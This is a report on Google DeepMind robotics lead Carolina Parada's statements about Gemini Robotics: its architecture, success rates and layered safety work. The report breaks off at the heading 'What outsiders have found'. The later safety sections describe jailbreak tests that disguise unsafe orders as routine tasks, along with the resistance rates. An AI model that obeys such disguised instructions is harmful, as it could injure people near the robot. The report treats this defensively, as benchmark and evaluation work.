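# Carolina Parada's public statements on general-purpose robots and robot safety

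## Who is Carolina Parada, and how do the robots she describes work?

Carolina Parada is vice president and head of robotics at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. Her team builds Gemini Robotics, a family of AI models that control robots. The models are based on Gemini, Google's general model for text, images, sound and video, and the team released the first of them in March 2025. Since then Parada has been the project's main public representative, signing most of its announcements, speaking at conferences and giving interviews.

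Parada speaks about general-purpose robots, machines that could do many kinds of work in many places. Most robots today either repeat a short sequence of movements that engineers have programmed or have a person controlling them remotely. A skill that works on one robot rarely works on another with a different shape. Parada proposes a shared "intelligence layer", software that could run any robot body.

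Parada worked on speech technology and self-driving cars before joining Google's robotics team. Her speaker biography from the RAISE Summit, a technology conference in Paris, lists her as a lead in Google's speech team, where her research went into Voice Search, "Ok Google" and the Google Home speaker. She also led teams at the chipmaker Nvidia working on perception for self-driving cars, the software that turns sensor data into a usable picture of the road. At a press briefing covered in Axios' *Google looks to give AI its arms and legs* (2025), she said that useful robots "need to understand you" and the world around them, and then act safely. Her earlier work involved similar problems, though the connection is an inference. A voice assistant has to respond to everyday speech, and a car has to interpret a changing scene quickly enough to avoid hitting anyone. Meares (2025), in *How we built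 the new family of Gemini Robotics models*, a piece for Google's own blog, traces her interest in robots to childhood science-fiction cartoons and dreams of automated chores.

Her vice-presidency is recent. *Carolina Parada*, a speaker page from the Las Vegas electronics show CES, still listed her as a senior director for a panel on 5 January 2026.

### What she has said, and where

Her main statements date from March 2025 to November 2026. She signed all five company posts below, including those on the On-Device model and Gemini Robotics 1.5.

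- 12 March 2025, launch post. Parada's *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (2025) introduced the first two models and set out what a useful robot must be: general, interactive and dexterous.
- 22 May 2025, podcast. Fry's *Redefining Robotics with Carolina Parada* (2025), a 45-minute episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, brought in the comparison with slow and fast thinking.
- 15 June 2025, keynote at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. Parada's *Gemini Robotics, Bringing AI to the Physical World* took the subject to an audience of researchers.
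- 24 June 2025, On-Device post. Parada's *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (2025) presented a model that runs on the robot itself, with no need for a network.
- 25 September 2025, post on version 1.5. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (2025) described the two models working as a pair, one planning and the other moving.
- Autumn 2025, interview with The Humanoid Hub. RoboHorizon's *DeepMind's Vision* (2025) quotes her claim that a single trained model runs several different robots, along with remarks on how her team's expectations had shifted.
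- 7 July 2026, keynote in Paris. The abstract of Parada's *From Language to Motion* (2026) called Gemini Robotics the "intelligence layer" for robots "of all shapes and sizes".
- 30 July 2026, post on version 2. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) added control of a humanoid's entire body and teamwork between robots.
- 10 November 2026, post on version 2.5. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presented the current movement model as the team's most capable, with gains in dexterity, reliability and safety.

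The posts and the podcast are complete, but the public record of her other statements is thinner. The CVPR programme lists a title and time for her talk but leaves the abstract blank, and the Paris abstract is only a few lines long. RoboHorizon's article quotes short passages from the Humanoid Hub interview amid the writer's own enthusiastic commentary. Reporters also quoted single remarks from briefings and conversations. In 2026, for example, she told WIRED that the goal was "physical AGI", a robot that can do anything a human can. Boston Dynamics, the robot maker, quoted her in its announcement of a partnership with Google DeepMind.

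It also seems safest to treat the company posts Parada signs as the company's position, and to give her spoken remarks more weight as evidence of what she thinks. She writes the posts as "we", and in the acknowledgements to versions 1.5 and 2 the team thanks Google's legal, marketing and communications departments.

Parada's colleagues wrote two further announcements. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) presented an update to the planning model in April 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presented its successor in July, on the same day as Parada's post on version 2. It explains in more detail than she does how the planning model supervises a robot.

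### Two models, one robot

The model that moves the robot's body is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It takes in camera images and an instruction and produces motor commands, where an ordinary language model would produce words. In the launch post, Parada described the VLA as Gemini 2.0 with physical actions added as a new kind of output. Her team made it by training Gemini further on data from robots. Parada told Meares that researchers in the field usually trained a model on a single task until it succeeded, but her team trained on a huge number of tasks together. The VLA shares its name with the whole family, so "Gemini Robotics 2" may mean the VLA alone or everything released with it.

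The other model does embodied reasoning (ER), by which Parada means understanding a physical scene well enough to act in it. It interprets camera images, breaks a request into steps and calls outside tools such as Google Search. When shown a coffee mug, the March 2025 version could propose a two-finger grasp on the handle and a safe path towards it.

At launch these were two separate offerings. Roboticists could connect the ER model to whatever control software they already had, and it could operate a robot by writing code. The September 2025 post joined it to the VLA, and Parada illustrated the arrangement with a robot that has to sort rubbish into compost, recycling and trash under local rules. The work goes roughly like this:

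1. The ER model searches online for the local recycling rules, identifies the objects in front of the robot and works out which bin each one belongs in.
2. It sends the VLA an instruction in ordinary language for one step of the plan.
3. The VLA converts that instruction, together with the camera images, into movements of the arms and hands.
4. The ER model estimates whether the step has succeeded. If it has, the next instruction follows. If it has not, the ER model can have the VLA try that step again without restarting the whole job.

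Step 4 matters a great deal because a planner that misjudges progress will move on too early or repeat finished work. Hansen and Xu tested this on ER 2 by having it place video frames in one of five bands, from 0–20% complete up to 80–100%. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, more often than the earlier and competing models in their comparison. An error may do little harm if the chosen band is next to the right one. ER 2 did better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds, though an error of that length could be enough to overfill a cup.

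When Gemini Robotics first came out, Parada said that robots using it do not learn as they do things, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google’s Gemini Robotics AI Model Reaches Into the Physical World*, a reprint of a WIRED article. By that account, a robot that drops a cup and picks it up again has corrected its mistake, but its model has not become better at handling cups.

Developers declare the VLA to the ER model as a tool, as they would a search engine, so they can easily replace the VLA with something else. Hansen and Xu ran ER 2 with a VLA on real robots, with a VLA in simulation, and with a person operating the robot by remote control. In another demonstration, ER 2 called the existing navigation and arm functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to have it fetch a bag of popcorn.

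RoboHorizon reports that Parada concluded from ChatGPT's appearance in 2022 that there is immense value in putting research into the hands of the public. With version 2, her team made the ER model available to any developer but gave the VLA only to early-access partners, so outsiders can test the robots' planning far more easily than their movement.

### One model, many bodies

In robotics, an embodiment is a particular robot body with its own shape, sensors and joints. Working across embodiments is difficult because the same instruction requires different motor commands on each one. Parada repeatedly mentions three: ALOHA 2, a two-armed research platform; a pair of Franka arms, common in university laboratories; and Apollo, a humanoid from the Texas company Apptronik.

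In September 2025 Parada reported that tasks the model had been trained on only with ALOHA 2 also worked on Apollo and the Franka arms, and vice versa. "It really is the same set of weights that works in all of them," she told The Humanoid Hub, referring to the numbers a model learns in training.

The model needs further training for each new robot body. The first On-Device model was trained only on ALOHA robots, and Parada wrote that the team then adapted it to the Franka arms and to Apollo. In July 2026 she said that adapting its successor to a new two-armed robot takes a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. That is little time and data by the standards of the field, where a new robot has often meant starting again.

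### Slow and fast thinking

The phrase "slow and fast thinking" comes from the producers' description of the May 2025 podcast, so it may not be Parada's wording. They use it for a "two-system approach" that allows both complex reasoning and rapid, reactive movement. It recalls the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's contrast between deliberate thought and quick, automatic responses. The producers don't name the two systems, which are probably the ER model and the VLA.

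The split exists because some tasks need faster reactions than others. A robot can take a few seconds to look up recycling rules, but an arm losing its grip on a glass must react immediately. In the launch post, Parada credited this quick reaction to the VLA, which replans and carries on if an object slips or someone moves it. The ER model handles slower failures, where a whole step has gone wrong. Reducing delay was also one of her reasons for the On-Device model, which avoids sending data over a network.

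Later versions fit the comparison less neatly. Since version 1.5, the VLA has been able to produce reasoning in words before it moves. When it is asked to sort laundry by colour, its reasoning starts with putting white clothes in the white bin and other colours in the black one, then moves to a step such as picking up the red sweater, and then to the motion that brings the sweater closer. The ER model has meanwhile become faster. Hansen and Xu designed ER 2 to work on the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one, so that the robot does not keep stopping to plan. The remaining difference is mostly that the ER model chooses the next action and the VLA performs it.

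### The watering can

In a simple example from Parada's July 2026 post, someone tells Apollo 2, Apptronik's newer humanoid, to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf." The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin. Earlier AI models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table. This single request requires coordinated movement of the legs, torso, arms and hands. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* rightly identifies that coordination as the hard part.

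Parada uses the example to show what the VLA can do, and she does not say whether the ER model took part. For a request this short, the VLA may have worked from the sentence alone. The table shows how the job would be split if both models were running, based on the roles that Parada, Hansen and Xu describe.

| Step | ER model | VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Matches the words to the can, the green bin and the bottom shelf; splits the job into steps; sends the first one | Receives the first step |
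| Walk to the table | Follows the video to judge when the robot has arrived | Moves the legs and keeps the body balanced |
| Pick up the can | Checks that the can is in the hand; orders another attempt if it is not | Reaches out and closes the fingers |
| Carry it to the shelves | Tracks progress; triggers a stop if a person comes too close | Walks while holding the can |
| Place it in the bin | Confirms that the can is in the green bin and ends the task | Lowers the body, reaches in and lets go |

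Parada concedes in the same post that her robots still need to move faster. According to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*, Google DeepMind trained the model for Apollo 2's shelf-tidying demonstration using remote operation by people, video examples and simulation.

The company did say what each model did in the factory trial it announced with version 2.5. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Apollo 2 robots worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sequenced containers. The ER model tracked the overall workflow, and the VLA controlled the arms and hands.

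## What does she mean by a general-purpose robot, and how close are the models?

In the March 2025 launch post, Parada named three qualities a robot's AI model needs for people to find the robot useful. It has to be general, meaning able to adapt to different situations. It has to be interactive, meaning able to understand instructions and react quickly when they change or when something moves. It also has to be dexterous enough for the things people do with their hands, such as folding origami or packing a snack into a bag.

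A robot can have one of these qualities without the others. Parada contrasts her robots with machines that repeat a fixed sequence of movements, which can be extremely precise but may fail if a part is in the wrong place. *Gemini Robotics 2*, Google DeepMind's product page for the July 2026 model, claims that the model can complete tasks "even if it hasn't been trained on them before." WIRED was more cautious about the model, reporting that AI models cannot yet perform a wide range of complex tasks without specific training.

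Both statements can be true. A model may manage a new request that uses familiar movements, such as putting a toy it hasn't seen before into a box, and still need training before it can tie a knot. Any claim that a model is general therefore depends on how hard the new tasks were.

By July 2026 the wording had shifted a little. In the abstract for her Paris keynote, Parada wrote that useful robots must reason about the world, interact naturally with people and control their bodies "with safe, high precision." Reasoning has replaced generality in the list, and the requirement on movement now includes safety.

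### Physical AGI

Parada's long-term goal goes well beyond the three requirements. In the Humanoid Hub interview of autumn 2025, which RoboHorizon quotes, she described her team's "north star" as "solving AGI in the physical world." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system that can match people at all kinds of mental work. In July 2026 she defined physical AGI for WIRED: "we get a robot to do anything that a human can." She called Gemini Robotics 2 another milestone toward that goal.

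That definition doesn't specify which human (a surgeon and a plumber can do very different things), how reliably the robot must succeed, or how fast. Taken literally, it also requires far more than usefulness, since people would still buy a robot that could only load dishwashers. It seems best to read physical AGI as the direction of the research and to judge the models by the three requirements, which can be met to different degrees and which a laboratory can test.

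### Generality in the 2025 tests

In the launch post, Parada gave a number for only one of the three, generality. She reported that Gemini Robotics, on average, "more than doubles" the performance of other leading VLAs on a broad generalisation benchmark.

Such tests change something the model saw in training and count how often the robot still succeeds. The change may be to the scene, such as a different tabletop or extra clutter; to the instruction, such as new wording or another language; or to the action, as when an object sits somewhere new and the arm has to reach for it differently. Google DeepMind (2026) kept to this scheme in its model card for On-Device 2, which lists scene, instruction and action generalisation among its tests, along with instructions for tasks outside the training data.

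A doubling shows little about how often the robot succeeded, because it is only a ratio. A rise from 20% to 45% would qualify, as would one from 40% to 85%, but only a robot with an 85% success rate would be much use in a kitchen. The comparison does support the narrower claim that Gemini Robotics performed much better in unfamiliar conditions than competing models from early 2025.

Parada's favourite evidence comes from informal tests her team ran before the launch. She told Meares that they gave a two-armed ALOHA robot requests it had never had before, using objects it had never seen. They put her shoe on the table and asked the robot to put some pens inside, and after a moment it did. Then they found a toy basketball hoop and asked for a "slam dunk." The robot did it on its first try, even though, Parada said, it "had never seen anything related to basketball."

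That last remark probably applies to the robot's training data rather than the underlying model. Gemini learned from a vast amount of text and images, some of which very likely showed a slam dunk. The trial is interesting because the VLA combined Gemini's idea of a dunk with grasping and placing learned from robot data, without an example of the combination. The movement, lifting a small ball and releasing it over a hoop, is close to ordinary pick-and-place work. Meares also does not say how many requests failed, so the story shows that such combinations can happen but not how often.

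Parada credits the result to training on a huge number of tasks together. "We expected to see generalization emerge," she told Meares, "and we were right." The 2025 model still needed demonstrations to learn new skills, as few as 100 for short tasks. That is a small number for a robot, but more than a person needs to learn a task like packing a lunchbox.

### One layer for every body

Parada wants the models to work across different robots as well as different tasks. Her aim, she said in a remark quoted by The Next Web, is to "build the intelligence layer that can be used by every robot." She had told Meares in 2025 that robots would eventually be "just another surface" on which people interact with AI, like phones and computers. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, puts the idea in more commercial terms. According to WIRED, he hopes to develop an AI operating system for many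 different robots, similar to Android, which many phone makers install on their own devices.

The phone comparison makes the job sound easier than it is. An Android app works much the same on any recent phone, but each robot needs different forces and joint angles to lift a box.

Parada's team tries to get around this with motion transfer, a technique introduced in version 1.5. The team trains one VLA on data from several kinds of robot, and the technique leads the model to form a shared understanding of motion and physics instead of a separate one for each body. If only the ALOHA data included opening a drawer, the part that carries over to Apollo would presumably be something like "hook the handle and pull straight back". The model would already have learned from Apollo's own data how Apollo's joints produce a pull.

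In the post on version 1.5 that Parada signed, Google DeepMind (2025) claimed that this works "without needing to specialize the model to each new embodiment." The claim holds for the three robots in the training mix. According to Parada, adapting On-Device 2 to robots outside that mix takes a few hours and typically fewer than 200 examples.

In the July 2026 post, Parada uses "a few hours" for both the amount of data and the adaptation time. The figure for data fits the 200 demonstrations, which would total a little over three hours if each lasted a minute. She doesn't specify whether the 200 cover one task or several, which greatly affects the cost of putting a new robot to work. Her team showed the result on three platforms, the Dexmate, the SO101 and the Trossen, which differ widely in shape, sensors and joints. Google DeepMind's model card also compares the new model with the first On-Device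 model. On robots that neither model had encountered before this last stage of training, the new one learned faster and reached a significantly higher success rate.

This is good evidence that the layer can transfer from one two-armed robot to another, but weaker evidence that it can transfer to "every robot." The adaptation figures apply only to two-armed machines, and the humanoid results come from a single manufacturer, Apptronik. Walking robots with other proportions or no arms would be a harder test of the strategy.

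### What the success rates show

Google DeepMind published separate success rates for individual tasks with Gemini Robotics 2. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports many of them, and *Gemini Robotics 2*, an analysis of the same charts by the software vendor eesel AI, gives the figure for precise insertion. According to gmagazine, a single saved copy of the model controlled all three set-ups, which is a small-scale example of the "intelligence layer" idea.

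| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a lightbulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Ziplock bag | 40% |
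| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Screw in a lightbulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo with two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo with two-fingered gripper | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The average success rate across the five SharpaWave tasks is 48.8%. Four tasks have rates between 32% and 44%, and the fifth, removing a lightbulb, raises the average. Removing a bulb succeeds more than twice as often as screwing one in, although both tasks use the same hand on the same robot. eesel AI's explanation is convincing: unscrewing tolerates imprecise movement, while screwing a bulb in requires keeping it aligned with the socket while applying torque.

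All five SharpaWave figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 attempts per task. If so, the dustpan and trash bag results differ by three successful attempts, and the true success rate for screwing in a bulb could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 55%. The order of the four weak tasks therefore means very little, but the gap between them and unscrewing is too large to be due to chance.

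eesel AI also points out that the simple gripper outperformed the elaborate hand almost everywhere, and concludes that more degrees of freedom (independent ways for a hand to move) brought worse results on fine work. The pattern is real, but its main example compares inserting a part with sealing a bag, which are different jobs, so the tasks themselves may explain much of the gap. Google DeepMind accepts the general point. Its own chart caption, which eesel AI quotes, concedes that multi-finger manipulation "remains challenging."

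Single-task success rates make robots look better than they would in daily use, because most chores consist of several tasks. At the 76.3% rate for picking something up from a shelf, a robot that has to pick up five things in a row will get all five only about 26% of the time, if each attempt is independent. If the planning model detects every failure and triggers one more attempt, the figure rises to about 75%. But this assumes that the robot can still reach the object and pick it up after a failed attempt, which is not true of a dropped glass.

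The results for Gemini Robotics 2.5 are broader but less detailed. Dotson (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model and next-generation gene prediction* that Google DeepMind tested the model on over 200 distinct tasks. Success rates ranged from 30% to 100% across tasks, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster than with the previous version. A one-minute job would now take 42 to 50 seconds, depending on how "faster" is defined.

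A range that wide is hard to interpret without knowing how the tasks are distributed within it. The model would be close to practical for many jobs if it scored above 90% on 180 of the 200 tasks, but it would still be a laboratory system if most scores were near 50%. Dotson's 96% for packing car parts at Mercedes-Benz covers one job in one setting. The bottom of the range has barely changed since version 2, from 32% to 30%, though the team may only have added harder tasks. A gain in speed over an earlier robot doesn't show how the new one compares with a person, which is the comparison needed to judge physical AGI.

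In July 2026 Parada wrote that her team was still working on precision and speed "to achieve human-level dexterity." But on the product page for the model she announced in November, the company claims that the model "unlocks human-level dexterity" with 22-jointed hands. Her July wording is still the better description. Success rates as low as 30% are hard to reconcile with human-level dexterity unless people also often fail at the tasks with the lowest rates, which seems unlikely.

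### Could a general model do the job?

Parada's models have always been adaptations of Gemini, so the "intelligence layer" could one day be Gemini itself, with no special version for robots. This has largely happened already for the planning half of the system.

The specialised planner began with a large lead. In March 2025 Parada reported that the first ER model, when handling everything from perception to writing the control code, succeeded two to three times as often as plain Gemini 2.0. In April 2026 Graesser and Xu reported that ER 1.6 was still ahead of the general Gemini 3.0 Flash at pointing, counting and recognising when a task had succeeded (Google DeepMind, 2026). In July Hansen and Xu instead wrote that ER 2 competed closely with much larger models at finding the moment of a key event, and stressed that it was four times as fast, at a fraction of the computing cost.

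General models then improved on both counts. On 13 October 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) reported that Argon, Google's general frontier model, scored 87% on ERQA, a benchmark of questions about physical and spatial problems, ahead of every other frontier model. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which is faster and cheaper to run, followed a month later. According to *Google Adds Gemini 4 Neon With Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 58 Score* (Hunt, 2026), Google brought ER 2's specialised skills into Hydrogen, which now beats ER 2 on ERQA tasks such as matching points between camera views and reasoning about paths in three dimensions. The cost and speed case for a separate planner therefore looks much weaker than it did in July.

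In *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called the model "our daily driver for agentic workflows", meaning a fast model for software agents and everyday tasks. Parada had thanked Koray Kavukcuoglu in July for his leadership and support of her project. Parada starts with robots and wants one layer beneath all of them, while Kavukcuoglu introduces a model for general work that can also run a robot.

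Replacing the VLA is harder, although the general models have made a start. Rao, who is also on the Gemini Robotics team, showed Argon using a robot arm to put a fallen mug upright and place a crumpled napkin inside it, without having been trained for the task. Argon chose from ready-made commands such as "grasp", "place" and "move until contact", whereas a VLA produces motor commands itself. The team gave Argon a camera image overlaid with a two-centimetre grid and markers for the gripper's position. Argon looked at the image, chose a command, waited for the arm to finish and looked again. Rao's instructions allow for as few as two of these calls for a simple job and up to 20 for a delicate one.

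In a more ambitious demonstration, Argon had Boston Dynamics' Spot throw soda cans into a bin with a foot pedal. Argon first built a simulated copy of the bin and used it to practise balancing on three legs. Spot then stepped on the real pedal and dropped a can inside. Few robots have prepared for a task this way, and it suggests how a general model might learn new skills without hundreds of human demonstrations. But people again did part of the work. They supplied a packaged skill for moving Spot and told Argon to have two other agents check the positions of the foot and the hand. Rao shows videos of successes but gives no success rates for either demonstration.

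Hunt reports that Hydrogen scored 58 on Robotics 0.1, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which the model controls a real six-jointed arm through eight tabletop tasks, including pouring a drink and packing blocks into a box. Argon does about as well at a higher cost. Hunt gives no breakdown by task, so the score has the same weakness as the averages above. Google also released a robotics plugin for Antigravity, its tool for building software with AI agents. With it, Hydrogen can install the software for a new arm, find the camera, calibrate the arm and run test motions in about ten minutes. This process connects the arm so that it responds to commands, whereas the few hours that On-Device 2 takes are spent teaching the model to move an unfamiliar body well.

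The main obstacle for a general model is the time it takes to produce each command. A short delay matters little when a robot is picking up a mug from a table, but a humanoid that starts to tip over can fall before the next command arrives. The published demonstrations of Argon and Hydrogen use small arms at tables and a four-legged robot with its own balancing software, so they don't test the kind of whole-body control that Gemini Robotics 2 introduced.

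The general models may do more to improve the VLA than to replace it. Google DeepMind told Dotson that Argon's capabilities had helped robots learn more skills with version 2.5, and learn them faster. According to Rao, Argon can help by turning camera footage into simulations for practice, labeling recordings of robots at work and estimating how far along each task is. On present evidence, the ER model is the part of Parada's system most likely to become part of Gemini, while the VLA will probably last until a general model can react quickly enough when a robot is falling.

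## What does she say makes a robot safe, and what has been tested?

In the March 2025 launch post, Parada described a "layered, holistic approach" to safety, running from motor control at the bottom to an understanding of the situation at the top. Both matter because a humanoid that understands its instructions perfectly can still injure someone by falling on them, and one with perfect balance can still do harm by putting the wrong thing in the wrong place.

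The bottom layer is physical safety, which means avoiding harm from the robot's motion and force. If an arm meets a person's hand, for example, a controller can limit how hard the arm pushes. Parada also lists avoiding collisions and keeping mobile robots stable as classic measures. Each robot body needs its own controllers for this, and engineers can connect the ER model to them.

The top layer is semantic safety, which means judging whether an action is safe based on what the objects, the people and the request mean. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove. That action would be unsafe even if the robot's arm moved gently and didn't bump into anything.

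### Why a robot needs both

Conventional safeguards address hazards that an engineer can specify in advance, such as excessive speed or too little distance. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, a study of robots run by general AI models, point out that a robot may avoid collisions and still put an electronic device in water. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) open *What “Safe Robot” Means* with a request to a robot for a "nice and toasty" bath, then imagine humanoids working in an overcrowded care home. Limiting a robot's grip force won't stop it from running a bath that scalds a frail resident.

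Good judgement doesn't make up for bad movement either. In the physical trials by Zhu and colleagues, Grok 4.7 drove a robot arm into the tabletop and into its own wrist camera. Part of the harm they recorded for that model came from unstable motion rather than a bad decision.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the company's page on robot safety, adds operational safeguards to the physical and semantic ones and compares them all to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. The comparison works well for a hazard that several layers can catch, such as an arm swinging towards someone's head, but less well for peanuts served to a person with a nut allergy. Force limits and collision avoidance can't prevent that mistake, so the model's judgement may be the only safeguard against it.

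### Rules in plain language

The group's early attempt at the top layer was a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that the model reads before it chooses a task. Ahn and colleagues wrote one by hand in 2024, and Parada describes it as inspired by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm a human. The constitution helped a language model pick safer tasks. But a short, handwritten list can't cover every odd situation in a home or a hospital, so Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, set out to generate both the rules and the test questions automatically.

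For the part of their test that uses pictures, the process went like this:

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked at an ordinary video frame of a home or office, filmed by a robot or by a person wearing a camera, and proposed a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a chainsaw to a table.
2. An image generator, Imagen 3, made the change.
3. Gemini invented several situations to go with the new picture and wrote harmless, helpful and harmful instructions for each. Cutting off a table leg with the chainsaw might suit a demolition robot but not a butler clearing the dining table.
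4. In the same pass, Gemini wrote rules against the harmful instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

Other questions came from records of real accidents. The team took 338,265 injury cases from 2023, reported by a sample of about 100 American hospitals, and used Gemini to write an imagined account of the moments before each injury. One question is whether it would be undesirable for a man slicing carrots on a mandoline to forget the guard. The rest came from science fiction and ethical dilemmas. The team released the collection as the ASIMOV Benchmark.

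A model receives a situation and an instruction, sometimes with a picture, and classifies the instruction as undesirable or not. If it also has a constitution, it classifies whether the instruction breaks the rules. The alignment rate is the share of the model's answers that match people's. The rate was 84.3% with the best generated constitution, higher than with no constitution or with constitutions written by people.

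The team improved the rules by having a language model repeatedly invent a case where a rule fails and amend the rule to handle it. Asimov's first law, taken literally, would stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so under the amended version the robot should minimise harm. Such amendments raised one generated constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

A rate of 84.3% means the model still disagrees with people on about one question in six. Some disagreement is unavoidable because, as the paper acknowledges, people differ on what is desirable. Using Gemini to write questions for models like itself is also circular. Partly for this reason, the team collected 159 instructions by hand, choosing ones that make sense only with the picture. For example, "Place finger under this" is safe if the picture shows a feather but not if it shows a knife.

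Sermanet and colleagues argue that even a model with common sense needs written rules, because the small, fast models robots need may know less about safety, and because people can read and edit a constitution but not a model's weights. When they told a model to swap good and bad, a long, detailed constitution held up better than a short one. But a constitution doesn't help if someone tampers with the camera feed. They propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction before it reached the robot's body, but had not built one. They meant their constitutions for research, not for any use that requires a safety guarantee.

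### From judging a scene to supervising a robot

Most of those questions concern a single instruction at a single moment. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* presents a second version of the benchmark, which adds videos of safe situations becoming unsafe and tests whether a model detects the risk and intervenes. In an example on Google DeepMind's safety page, a model is given a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies electric shock as the danger and puts the last chance to intervene at 3.5 seconds. The same project trained models to reason about a particular robot's physical limits, which a developer writes into the model's instructions.

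ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada introduced in July 2026, moves to the ER model's job of supervising the VLA, which it calls as a tool. Parada lists three abilities that the benchmark measures:

- Refusing unsafe tool calls. A planner that sees a lit burner, for instance, should not have the VLA put a tea towel on it.
- Predicting whether a task is possible. A robot that starts to lift a crate too heavy for its arms may drop it.
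- Asking a person for help when unsure, as when two bottles look alike and only one holds bleach.

Hansen and Xu add monitoring of the surroundings to the list. The combination is sensible because a robot can score well on refusal alone while doing little useful work. When Zhu and colleagues tested the Dream API, a commercial service that controls robots, it caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but safely did what the test required in only 28.2% of them.

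Parada also reports that ER 2 is better at detecting people nearby and can bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. In Hansen and Xu's tests, ER 2 stopped a humanoid and had it resume work only once the area was clear. They report that ER 2 did better than ER 1.6 and other leading models at noticing people and following safety instructions. Google DeepMind also claims "significant gains" on both in ER 2's model card, and gives its detailed results separately in *Gemini Robotics 2: Safety Technical Report*.

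How close a person can safely stand to a factory robot depends on how often the robot misses someone and how long it takes to stop. Neither launch post gives those figures in its text, and a ranking against other models can't replace them. If ER 2 took 0.96 seconds to detect a person, the same as its average error in finding events on video, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second would come about 1.3 metres closer before the robot began to brake. This is only an illustration, because the two tasks are different, but it suggests why a conventional sensor wired to a brake is still useful.

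Parada calls such a stop "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards", the rules for robots that share space with people. Having the function does not mean it has been certified. Google DeepMind's safety page, which discusses version 1.5, describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system." It also leaves users responsible for operating the models and their equipment safely.

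### Safety while moving

A robot that stopped every time someone walked past would get little done in a busy workshop. With version 2.5, Google DeepMind introduced guidance that acts while the robot is moving. Such guidance generally adjusts a model's next movements as it produces them, so an arm can move around a hand and keep working. The company reported gains in safe task completion of 33% near obstacles and 43% near people.

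Those percentages could be relative gains or percentage points. If the robot had safely completed half of its tasks before, for example, relative gains would raise the rates to 66.5% near obstacles and 71.5% near people, while percentage-point gains would raise them to 83% and 93%. The relative reading, which implies a smaller improvement, is more likely because a "43% gain" usually means a relative one.

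Because no rate can exceed 100%, the robot's earlier rate of finishing safely near people was at most 70% if the 43% gain is relative, or 57% if it is in percentage points. Either way, the robot had failed to finish safely in at least three of every ten trials near people and at least a quarter of trials with obstacles. Some of those failures may have been harmless, with the robot just not finishing.

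### Resisting people who want it to misbehave

A jailbreak is an attempt to get an AI model to break its safety rules. On the day it announced version 2.5, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source test of whether a robot's model resists instructions that disguise something unsafe as a routine task. The company also reported 99.5% resistance to jailbreaks for version 2.5, compared with 82% for ER 2.

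The higher score, 99.5%, belongs to the general model Gemini 4 Argon, not the version 2.5 VLA, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). EconoTimes adds that the company did not identify the figure as a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, so it may not come from the new benchmark.

If both models faced the same attacks, the improvement is large. About one attempt in six got past ER 2, compared with one in 200 for Argon. But an attacker who made four independent attempts against ER 2 would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. Reaching the same chance against Argon would take nearly 160 attempts. The improvement protects a robot only if it takes its orders from Argon, and in the Mercedes-Benz trial an ER model tracked the work.

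A developer's own tests are useful for comparing versions in this way. The team can keep the scenes and scoring fixed to see whether a change helped, and it can test models that few outsiders can use, such as the VLA. But the team also chooses the hazards and can train its models on similar ones, and a score on those scenes doesn't measure the accident rate. Publishing the questions helps because other researchers can look for missing hazards and run the tests on any model they can access.

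A robot with a high score can still cause many accidents. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day and acting as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes daily, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. Parada's July post lists one of those colleagues, Brady, as a member of the Gemini Robotics team.

### What outsiders have found

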